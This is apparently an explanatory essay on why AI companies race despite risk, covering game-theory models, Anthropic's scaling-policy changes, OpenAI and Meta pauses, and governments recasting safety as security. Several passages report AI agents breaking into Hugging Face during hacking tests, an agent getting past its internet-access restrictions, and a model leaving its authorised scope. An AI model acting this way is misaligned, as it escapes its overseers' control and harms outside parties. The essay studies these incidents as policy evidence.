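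Rinehart and Adler disagree less than their titles suggest, because Rinehart's evidence concerns tools that make models better products, while Adler worries about developers that can sell a good product without taking every precaution. When Adler tested ChatGPT for flattery again in May, after the promised fixes, he called the results "extremely weird". Commercial pressure had produced a quick response to a very visible fault, but even then he did not think it was properly fixed.

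### Why companies race when they expect to lose

The worked example didn't explain where the rival came from. Economists have built models in which each company's pace depends on the others'. An early and influential one comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, safety slows a developer down, the winner's level of safety determines the risk of disaster, and a disaster leaves every developer with nothing. A developer that cuts safety is more likely to win, which gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs.

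Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, added market structure to this picture. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of what the economists call "doom" but delays AGI. They assume that being first is enormously valuable and that doom would hurt every firm, whichever one caused it.

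Their main result is that splitting the same resources among more firms makes the race more dangerous. Each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed and less to safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. In most markets, by contrast, competition usually benefits customers and encourages innovation.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size. Below it, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI, but above it, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda's explanation, given to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she teaches, is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had raced, so it might as well race and hope to win.

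In another example with invented numbers, two companies could build AGI. The winner would earn $100 billion if all went well, but there is a 40 percent chance of a catastrophe that would cost each company $300 billion. A company with no rival would expect to lose $60 billion by going ahead (60 percent of $100 billion, minus 40 percent of $300 billion), so it would stay out. If its rival is going ahead anyway, a company that stays out expects to lose $120 billion. By joining, it gets an even chance of winning and expects to lose only $90 billion, provided that its entry doesn't make the catastrophe more likely. Both companies can therefore have good reason to race, even though each expects to end up poorer than if neither built AGI.

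Executives who warn about AI while spending billions to build it may be in this position, so their warnings could be sincere. The same reasoning could explain why a company would ask for rules that bind itself. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported one such appeal in September 2026. Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School of Public Policy that companies need not be acting out of public-minded restraint when they call for industry-wide rules, because common limits relieve each firm of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

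Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. When there are few firms, extra resources can reduce the risk because the firms spend some of them on safety, so limiting access to computing power could increase the risk. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

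Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that adding a government-backed project that puts safety before speed could make the AI race less dangerous, both by offering a safer route to AGI and by encouraging private firms to be more careful. In their model, adding another private firm has the opposite effect.

### When it pays to go slower

A company can sometimes gain by committing to go slower. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if it convinces its competitors that it will spend more on safety and move more cautiously, they should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In the worked example, a slower rival would lower the cost of the delay from $600 million towards $400 million, and the test could become profitable again. This works only if the rivals believe the commitment and slow down enough in response. If they keep going, the company loses market share.

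Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, simulated how much rivals would respond if one lab slowed down. Three labs start with AI that automates AI engineering and work toward AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and have a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they all follow a rule chosen to maximize their joint returns, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 percent. The rule ignores harm to anyone outside the labs, so in the simulation the labs would want it for purely selfish reasons. But if only one lab adopts the slower pace, the other two slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less.

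In Gan's simulation, labs race because each counts only its own share of their combined loss and because they compete for commercial leadership. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, roughly the sum of the monthly risks. With a monthly discount rate of 0.25 percent, labs acting together would accept another month's delay if it cut the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. Each of three separate labs counts only a third of the combined loss, so it requires a cut three times as large, 0.0075. At racing speed, another month would cut the hazard by 0.083, about eleven times that threshold, but the labs still don't wait because of the contest for commercial leadership.

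Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then chose how strongly the labs respond to the contest so that they would race at that speed. His figures therefore show how strong the incentive to win would have to be in such a scenario, not how strong it is. If the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent instead, the contest explains less of the difference between racing and a common rule.

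At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange and ask why two firms might fail to stop even when both would prefer to.

Their answer depends first on how high the risk is. A firm keeps going whatever its rival does when the risk is low compared with the profit from further development. When the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. The invented AGI race works the same way. At a 40 percent risk of catastrophe, neither company would race if it knew the other would not. At 20 percent, a company would race even if its rival stayed out, because it would expect to gain $20 billion. If both race, each expects to lose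 $20 billion. Both would be better off with a binding agreement not to race, but each would be tempted to break it.

Even when stopping is the better choice for both firms, each has to notice when the other stops and trust that it will. In the model, a firm that stops keeps earning from the technology it already has. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, competition makes them continue past the point where a monopolist would stop, but only up to a definite limit. If they detect it too slowly, they may race until there is a disaster. They may also do so if each thinks the other is too likely never to stop. Faster detection doesn't always help, because a firm that will learn quickly when its rival stops may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first.

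Whether a pause is in a company's interest also depends on timing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop their technology while safety improves at its own pace. When neither is ahead and their technology is only a little beyond what is safe, both can pause. When it is too far beyond, they race despite the greater danger, because safety would take longer to catch up, which makes a pause less attractive.

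These models mostly describe evenly matched firms that calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested human players in a simplified race and reports that falling behind led them to make less safe choices. A leader that wants to slow down may therefore have trouble persuading the companies behind it to do the same.

### Changing what safety pays

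A government can make a safety measure profitable by changing the company's costs and benefits. Legal liability raises the company's own loss from an accident. In the worked example with no customer premium, the company would run its $400 million test if an accident cost it $40 billion instead of $10 billion. To add that $30 billion, a court would have to make the company pay for part of the $200 billion that others lose, and the company would need enough money to pay.

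*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that, despite that limit, well-designed liability could help prevent even a catastrophe that would leave no courts or companies. The same failure to control a system can cause either a smaller accident or an existential one, and a developer can't know in advance which it will cause. A developer that holds back an uncertified model for fear of lawsuits after a smaller accident therefore also reduces the risk of an existential one.

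In *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law review article, the law professors Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel propose using taxes to make safety research profitable without making other research unprofitable. They estimate that AI labs spend at least tens of times as much on improving capability as on safety, and in some cases hundreds of times as much. They take this approach because American politicians resist rules that would slow domestic companies but not Chinese ones. They propose a tax credit for safety research, incentives for consumers who buy secure AI products, and a mechanism that takes tax benefits back from unsafe developers and spends the money on public safety projects.

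These instruments would affect the four-week test differently. A research credit covers part of what a company spends, but the test's main cost is lost sales. Suppose that $60 million of the $400 million goes on staff and computing. ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025), a separate proposal, uses a 25 percent credit. At that rate, the company would get back $15 million and would still skip the test. The credit might help later, if it paid for research that made testing faster. An incentive for consumers would affect the premium directly, so a $350 million incentive could change the decision, at least until a rival appeared. Taking back tax benefits would make skipping the test more expensive.

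Each of these requires someone to decide what counts as safety. The technique that made GPT-3 follow instructions improved both its safety and its usefulness, so a company could claim credit for work it would have done anyway. Officials would also have to certify which products are secure, which Akerlof's buyers could not judge for themselves. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists measurement as one difficulty of AI taxes, along with the risk that activity moves elsewhere. It concludes that governments must match a tax to the specific harm it is meant to reduce.

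Subsidies can also change the race between developers. Jensen (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, found that subsidizing a developer that cares much more about safety than its rivals often makes the outcome safer, while subsidizing one that cares only somewhat more can often do harm. Extra safety spending may achieve little while the labs keep racing. When Gan required every lab in his simulation to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety, five times the starting share, the chance of catastrophe was still 53.6 percent, down from 75 percent.

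## Do companies keep safety commitments that put them behind rivals?

A company that considered only its own finances would drop a safety measure as soon as a competitor made it unprofitable. Since 2023 several AI companies have publicly promised to do better, and by the end of 2026 some of those promises had become expensive to keep. The companies' responses are better evidence of their priorities than an economic model, but they need interpretation. A company may withdraw a promise because it has learned that the promise was a bad one, or accept a cost to avoid a larger one, such as a lawsuit.

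### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy matched dangerous abilities with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's models become more dangerous faster than it can build the safeguards. The promise applied regardless of what competitors did, so keeping it could have meant falling behind them.

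The policy did change what Anthropic built. ASL-3 mainly concerned people with modest resources who might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. To meet this standard, Anthropic developed classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. In a post about the policy's record, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had done this alone and at a reasonable cost.

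The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the company had also been loosening some of its requirements. In October 2024 it lengthened the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before reaching it. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that would-be weapon makers were more likely to get around a model's safeguards than to steal the model. Each change had a technical argument behind it, but each also made the policy easier to satisfy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that requirements had changed somewhat when they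 were inconvenient.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026, removed the unconditional promise to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update yet. Anthropic now lists what it plans to do whatever happens separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also sets itself public goals and will openly grade its progress towards them, but it does not treat them as hard commitments. In return, it promises more disclosure, including a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, for some models, a review by outside experts.

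Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, tests were less decisive than it had hoped. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A slower laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and more powerful models came out before such trials ended. Second, governments had done little, and their attention had shifted to competitiveness and growth. Third, the higher safety levels might require measures that no company can take alone. The research institute RAND describes its strictest security standard, which is meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, as "currently not possible".

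These reasons rest on an argument about competition. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this had not happened yet, which means it withdrew the promise before the promise had ever forced it to pause. In a blunter statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, it attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

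The best defence of version 3.0 is that outsiders at least know what to expect from an honest, smaller promise, and the alternative might have been worse. Anthropic had left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined, so it could have kept its original promise and defined those levels to suit itself. It says it rejected that option because it would have undermined the policy's intent.

But Anthropic made the promise in 2023 even though it had rivals then too. It had hoped that governments would be coordinating the safeguards by the time the higher levels mattered. They weren't, which left the public relying on Anthropic's own restraint, and Anthropic then reduced its commitment. Mowshowitz objects that the commitment now relies on arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic itself.

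### Promises that depend on rivals

Under version 3.0, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a significant lead with a highly capable model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has the lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at the frontier can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their precautions and delay for as long as that takes.

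Neither promise covers a close race against careless competitors, where a delay would hurt Anthropic the most. The invented company in the previous section cancelled its four-week test in the same situation. Delaying also shrinks a company's lead. A developer that is six months ahead and delays for four months has two months left, which it may no longer consider significant.

Conditional promises can still do some good, because if each developer will be careful as long as the others are, they can all be careful without anyone falling behind. That requires the others to make similar promises and show that they are keeping them. Anthropic acknowledges this when it warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

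Under the April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

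The argument for OpenAI's clause is that a safeguard protects fewer people once the same dangerous help is available elsewhere, while the careful company still loses customers by keeping it. But a second source of dangerous help matters, because attackers can turn to it if the first developer fixes its model. And if every developer had such a clause, the least careful one could lower everyone's standards, even if each company stayed slightly stricter than the one it was following.

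### The Pentagon's demand

In the week that Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, it was still refusing to let the US military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until later that week to accept new terms, according to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*. If it refused, it could lose its Pentagon contracts or be labelled a "supply chain risk", which could restrict its part in defence programmes. Some rivals had already signed broader agreements.

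Anthropic kept the limits, and the Pentagon applied the label. The dispute went to court, where a federal injunction in March 2026 gave Anthropic some early protection. Philipp Dubach, who wrote a long profile of Amodei, cites the injunction as a sign that the tension between Anthropic's safety mission and its growth already has consequences.

Agreeing was in Anthropic's immediate commercial interest. In an October reply that Mowshowitz published, Amodei wrote that the company's stance "could have seriously damaged the company's future". The dispute later helped its reputation among engineers, but in February Anthropic couldn't be sure it would, and the label threatened more than one contract. This is among the strongest evidence that an AI company will risk its business for a limit it cares about.

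Anthropic's refusal to give in to Hegseth is weaker evidence about pausing, because the limits concerned what one customer could do with a model, not how powerful a model Anthropic would build. The argument for dropping the pause would also have supported giving in, because if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon could buy from a less careful supplier and Anthropic would lose its influence over military AI. Perhaps Anthropic refused because it thinks some uses are wrong for it to assist even if another company would, but treats catastrophic risk as a total to reduce by whatever means work. Or perhaps it judged that it could survive losing military business but not a long pause.

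### OpenAI's pauses and Meta's delay

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI said it had put a two-week pause on a kind of training that prepares models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also kept its largest planned run of that training on hold until 28 August.

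A month later, an agent in training got past the restrictions on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training of its most capable models and their use of tools. It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

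These pauses delayed OpenAI in a close race, but it had strong commercial reasons for them. Its agents had attacked another company, which exposed OpenAI to legal claims, and a US senator had opened an investigation. It was also seeking at least $30 billion from investors, according to Reuters. Business customers have little use for an agent that acts without authorisation. OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which it had released in September. So a leading developer can stop for weeks when a failure is public and embarrassing, but nobody outside OpenAI can say what it would do about a danger that only it knew about.

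Meta's example is less informative. In September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it loses less from a late model than Anthropic or OpenAI would. Zuckerberg also had a reason to publicise the delay, since he was suggesting the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

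### Two lists of evidence about Anthropic

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who scrutinises the leading companies, published nine pieces of evidence that Anthropic was not acting as its mission implied. Amodei replied at length, and Mowshowitz reproduced both lists.

Four of Calvin's items concern the company's speed. Anthropic had set up a team to design its own chips, made computing deals worth $500 billion, and spent heavily on using AI to speed up its research, and Claude now "leads" 26 percent of its AI development tasks. Two more concern weaker commitments in version 3.0 and in a separate compliance framework, which has no binding rules on how Anthropic uses its models internally. Calvin also cited a letter to Congress in which a faulty test set-up was blamed for incidents where Claude hacked outsiders. Anthropic later walked the letter back. His last two items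 were a remark that "you can't do safety from second place" and a draft federal bill that would have overridden parts of state law.

Amodei replied that the first four were ordinary business and predated his call for the industry to slow down. He said the looser frameworks were necessary for flexibility, and agreed that the company could have handled the letter, the remark and the bill better. He then listed decisions from the same year, including the Pentagon dispute, that he said had cost Anthropic far more. Others appear below, each with a commercial benefit that a sceptic might suggest.

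| What Anthropic did | Cost, according to Amodei | Possible commercial benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked biological questions very strictly | Legitimate biologists are frustrated, and competitors advertise looser filters | Less risk of blame for an attack |
| Kept its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June | A significant part of a lead of several months | Less risk that customers' systems are hacked with its product |
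| Backed California's Senate Bill 53 | Political danger when regulation was unpopular | A law close to what it already did |
| Supported limits on chip exports to China | Trouble with partners it depends on | Slower Chinese competitors |
| Stopped selling to companies under Chinese control | Significant short-term revenue | Harder for them to copy its models |

The benefits are not equally convincing. Anthropic's competitors could also face blame for a biological attack, yet Amodei says some of them chose looser filters, so fear of blame alone doesn't explain Anthropic's stricter ones. He also says that distillation, training a model on another model's answers, is generally not a major commercial threat to Anthropic. The benefits of Senate Bill 53 and the export limits are easier to see. Mowshowitz agreed that Amodei's decisions had come at a substantial cost, but thought that in several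 cases other considerations had forced the company to make them.

The two lists are compatible. Amodei's decisions show that Anthropic will give up sales, but it still builds more powerful models as fast as it can, according to Calvin's evidence. Holding back Mythos delayed a release, but Anthropic had already trained the model and could use it for its own work. None of the decisions on Amodei's list delayed the training of a more powerful model.

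The draft bill is the most awkward evidence for Anthropic, because it concerns rules for everyone. In June, Amodei (2026) had called in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for binding tests of advanced models, with power to block releases that fail. Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, found the company's draft weaker on enforcement than a compromise bill already before Congress, and accused Anthropic of protecting its business interests. He also quotes Charlie Bullock, who thought the draft fairly reasonable and offered a more sympathetic explanation for its weak spots, which is that a president hostile to one AI company could abuse strong emergency powers. Anthropic had grounds to worry about that after its dispute with the Pentagon, though acting on the worry would also mean lighter regulation of Anthropic.

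Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the draft did not include everything the company wanted and that Anthropic would revise the section on state law (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

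### Does a company have to lead to make AI safe?

Amodei told Calvin that much of what Calvin criticized followed from Anthropic's basic strategy, the race to the top, which works far better for a company at the frontier. The argument is that someone will build very powerful AI whether or not the careful companies do. Rivals watch the leading company most closely, and engineers want to work there. The leader can study the most advanced models and has time to wait when something looks wrong. A company that cares about safety should therefore try to lead, and the chips, computing deals and automated research on Calvin's list are part of how it does that.

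Amodei qualified this in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), acknowledging that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz concludes that a company could pursue a race to the top from second place. He thinks Anthropic is encouraging its rivals to copy both its precautions and its speed. That is a bad exchange if the precautions are inadequate, as he believes they are.

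The argument would be much weaker if rivals copied a leader's capabilities much faster than its precautions, and Dubach treats the relative speed as the deciding evidence. According to Amodei, the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart in capability. OpenAI followed Anthropic in publishing a safety framework within a few months, but Meta took far longer. A published framework is also much easier to copy than expensive security.

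The argument would also be weaker if companies had adopted the precautions because governments pressured them, a possibility that Dubach raises in *Two Anthropics*. In that case, a company could have achieved as much by campaigning for the regulation. It wouldn't need the best model to do that, although legislators may listen more closely to a company that has one.

A leader also has to be willing to give up some of its lead, because a lead would protect nobody if the company always considered it too small to reduce. Anthropic's handling of Mythos supports the theory on this point, since by Amodei's account the company gave up part of its advantage so that others could repair their software first.

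Finally, the company needs some point at which it would stop. Amodei writes that if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Anthropic would find that out. The original Responsible Scaling Policy was meant to answer this in advance by naming abilities that would trigger a pause, but Anthropic decided that it often couldn't tell whether a model had them. Unless Anthropic names some other finding that would change its mind, it can carry on whatever the results are.

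### Attempts to slow everyone down

A company that fears falling behind can try to persuade its competitors to slow down too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that the industry had to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which he thought could outrun people's ability to control it. The other was the Hugging Face attack, which made him fear that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over a large share of the computers on the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

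His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access that employees have, to check whether it follows the practices it claims to. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The agreement between companies needs government support, because competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing on how fast to develop their products.

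Even if nobody trusts anybody's motives, the evaluators could help each company see whether its rivals had really slowed down, which is crucial in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. He writes that developers who join the plan could gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI". That gives them a strategic reason to accept an agreement, whereas his earlier promises about Anthropic alone required the company to accept a disadvantage.

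Employees made a similar appeal in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, whose website Amodei links to when he states the goal of his plan. The letter binds no one, and employees can't set their company's pace. But managers who ignore employees asking for a slower pace may have trouble keeping them, so the letter could add to the recruiting pressure behind the race to the top.

The essay got a quick response. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman agreed with it and said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, and that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis expressed support. The evaluators have since started work at Anthropic, and a White House accord has encouraged similar steps elsewhere. But by December Mowshowitz found that the companies were not giving the evaluators the full access that "employee-like" suggests, partly to protect trade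 secrets.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but observes that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he called for a slowdown. A general slowdown could help the leading company stay ahead. Alberto mentions the view that Amodei's essay was marketing for the share sale, but prefers to take him at his word. Some politicians thought Amodei was asking for too little. According to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), Congressman Ro Khanna wanted a ban on AI that improves itself and criminal penalties for companies.

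On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wanted the time to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

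This six-week delay is closer to the original promise than anything on Amodei's October list, because it delays training a more powerful model. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race and said no security incident had prompted it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old, so a late successor could cost it a lot of revenue.

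The announcement came too late to raise the price of the shares in the offering, which rules out one commercial explanation, but others remain. Anthropic would lose much of its commercial advantage if someone stole its next model, so shareholders also benefit from better security. And only Anthropic knows whether it would otherwise have been ready to start in November.

Alongside the delay, Amodei proposed a law that would bar any model that is a large advance on earlier ones from helping to improve its successors for 60 to 90 days, so that people had time to study it first. Some legislators want stricter limits. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Congressman Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Anthropic is already testing a shorter wait of 14 days on its own new models, with an exception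 for safety and security research, although its competitors have no legal duty to do the same.

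## How have governments recast AI safety as a national interest?

If a government made every developer wait, no company would fall behind by being careful. But ministers have to want such a rule first, and people who ask for one often appeal to national strength. The engineers told their minister that a country needs reliable AI to lead. American and British officials have made the same argument at greater length since 2024, and both governments have renamed the public bodies that test AI models.

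### Trust, theft and time

One argument is that safety speeds up adoption. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, from February 2025, Kyle argued that businesses will use AI only if they can trust it. He added that the faster the government could keep the country safe, the faster people could use AI to create wealth. If he is right, a test that delays one product by four weeks might still speed up the economy as a whole.

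The adoption argument, like the argument about customers, works best for faults that users notice. A minister who cares only about adoption has little reason to reduce the risk of a rare catastrophe before one happens.

Governments also worry about theft. A rival that steals a model gets its abilities without paying to develop them, and can remove its safeguards. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state could spy on most companies' AI projects with one undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in the messaging program Slack. Armed forces also want reliable AI, because a system that fails in battle endangers the soldiers who depend on it.

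A lead in AI can also give a country, like a company, more time for testing. Some advocates of caution therefore want the United States to be further ahead of China. But a minister who has come to see the lead as the goal may refuse to give up any of it for testing.

### Biden's memorandum of October 2024

President Biden used several of these arguments in an instruction to the US government, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its premise was that advances in frontier AI would soon have major consequences for national security and foreign policy, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024). The first of its three objectives was to lead the world's development of "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". Biden argued that the United States had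 historically led in technology partly by developing the tests and standards that made worldwide adoption reliable, so testing AI would be essential to preserving its lead.

Biden also argued the reverse, that losing the American lead in AI would erode safety, human rights and democratic norms worldwide, and that keeping it would help like-minded partners reduce misuse and accidents together. This argument can justify much more than testing, as can Anthropic's similar argument for building frontier models. To protect the lead, Biden ordered agencies to speed up visas for AI experts, simplify permits for data centres and guard against foreign spies.

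In his memorandum on AI and national security, Biden gave ethical reasons as well as strategic ones. He required the government to protect human rights, civil liberties and privacy even when it used AI for national security. He also told the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, to lead voluntary tests of frontier models. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, the ability of systems to act on their own and, where appropriate, discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression. Donald Trump took office less than three months after the memorandum, so it is better evidence of what Biden's officials wanted than of what they achieved.

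### Deterrence as a reason for caution

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They want governments to handle AI as they have handled nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They count rival states, terrorists and uncontrolled AI systems as threats to national security. A state that loses control of a powerful system endangers every state, including itself, so the paper can argue for caution without appealing to a duty to foreigners.

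The main proposal of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang relies on deterrence. A state racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, threatens its rivals with disaster if it loses control of the system and domination if it keeps control. The rivals therefore have reason to stop it. They could spy on the project and secretly sabotage it, then launch open cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. If every state expects this response, none should dare to race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

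Deterrence could slow a dangerous race even if no government cared about people in other countries. But each state would have to know what the others were building and tell a reckless project from an ordinary one, and a mistake could start a war. To reduce that danger, the three writers recommend inspections, a clear understanding of how each side would escalate, and building data centres far from cities.

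Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also recognize that rivalry could undermine the caution they want. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of that at three in a million. Hendrycks and his coauthors warn that officials in an AI race might accept a 10 percent or higher chance of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind.

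### The safety case for chip export controls

*Superintelligence Strategy* also argues on safety grounds for export controls on the specialised chips that train and run advanced AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to treat these chips like enriched uranium. Chips are easier to control than software and ideas because they are physical objects that few companies can make. The computing power that goes into a model is also a good guide to its abilities. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95 percent between computing power and scores on standard tests. Terrorists without many chips would therefore struggle to build a dangerous model of their own.

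Under their plan, a seller would apply for a licence that named the chips, the buyer and any intended transfers. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor the chips between visits. An update to a chip's built-in software could let the chip estimate its location from signal delays and shut itself down if it was in the wrong country. The three writers expect these measures to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, but not to stop all smuggling.

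Using chip export controls to stop terrorists is an ordinary safety argument, and China would benefit from the controls too. The safety argument for using them to hold back China also assumes that the United States would use a longer lead to be careful. People who reject that assumption may still support the controls because they want their country to win. But an official with the same goal may decide that selling chips works better than withholding them. The US Department of Commerce later allowed G42, in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, saying the approvals would "promote continued American AI dominance".

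### Britain renames its institute

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at an international summit in November 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* described it as the first state-backed body to work on the safety of advanced AI in the public interest. The institute's stated mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid or unexpected advances in AI.

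Peter Kyle, the UK's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in his Munich speech on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the new name would reflect a focus on AI risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would get a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and would assess risks with the Ministry of Defence's scientists. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

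The people in charge said little had changed. Kyle announced a "renewed focus" but said the institute's work "won't change". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had.

Critics thought the job had become narrower. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) objected that all the harms on the new list had a clear perpetrator. An AI system that helps run a water supply or an electricity grid, though, can fail without being attacked. The Center compared the new focus to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether it is safe.

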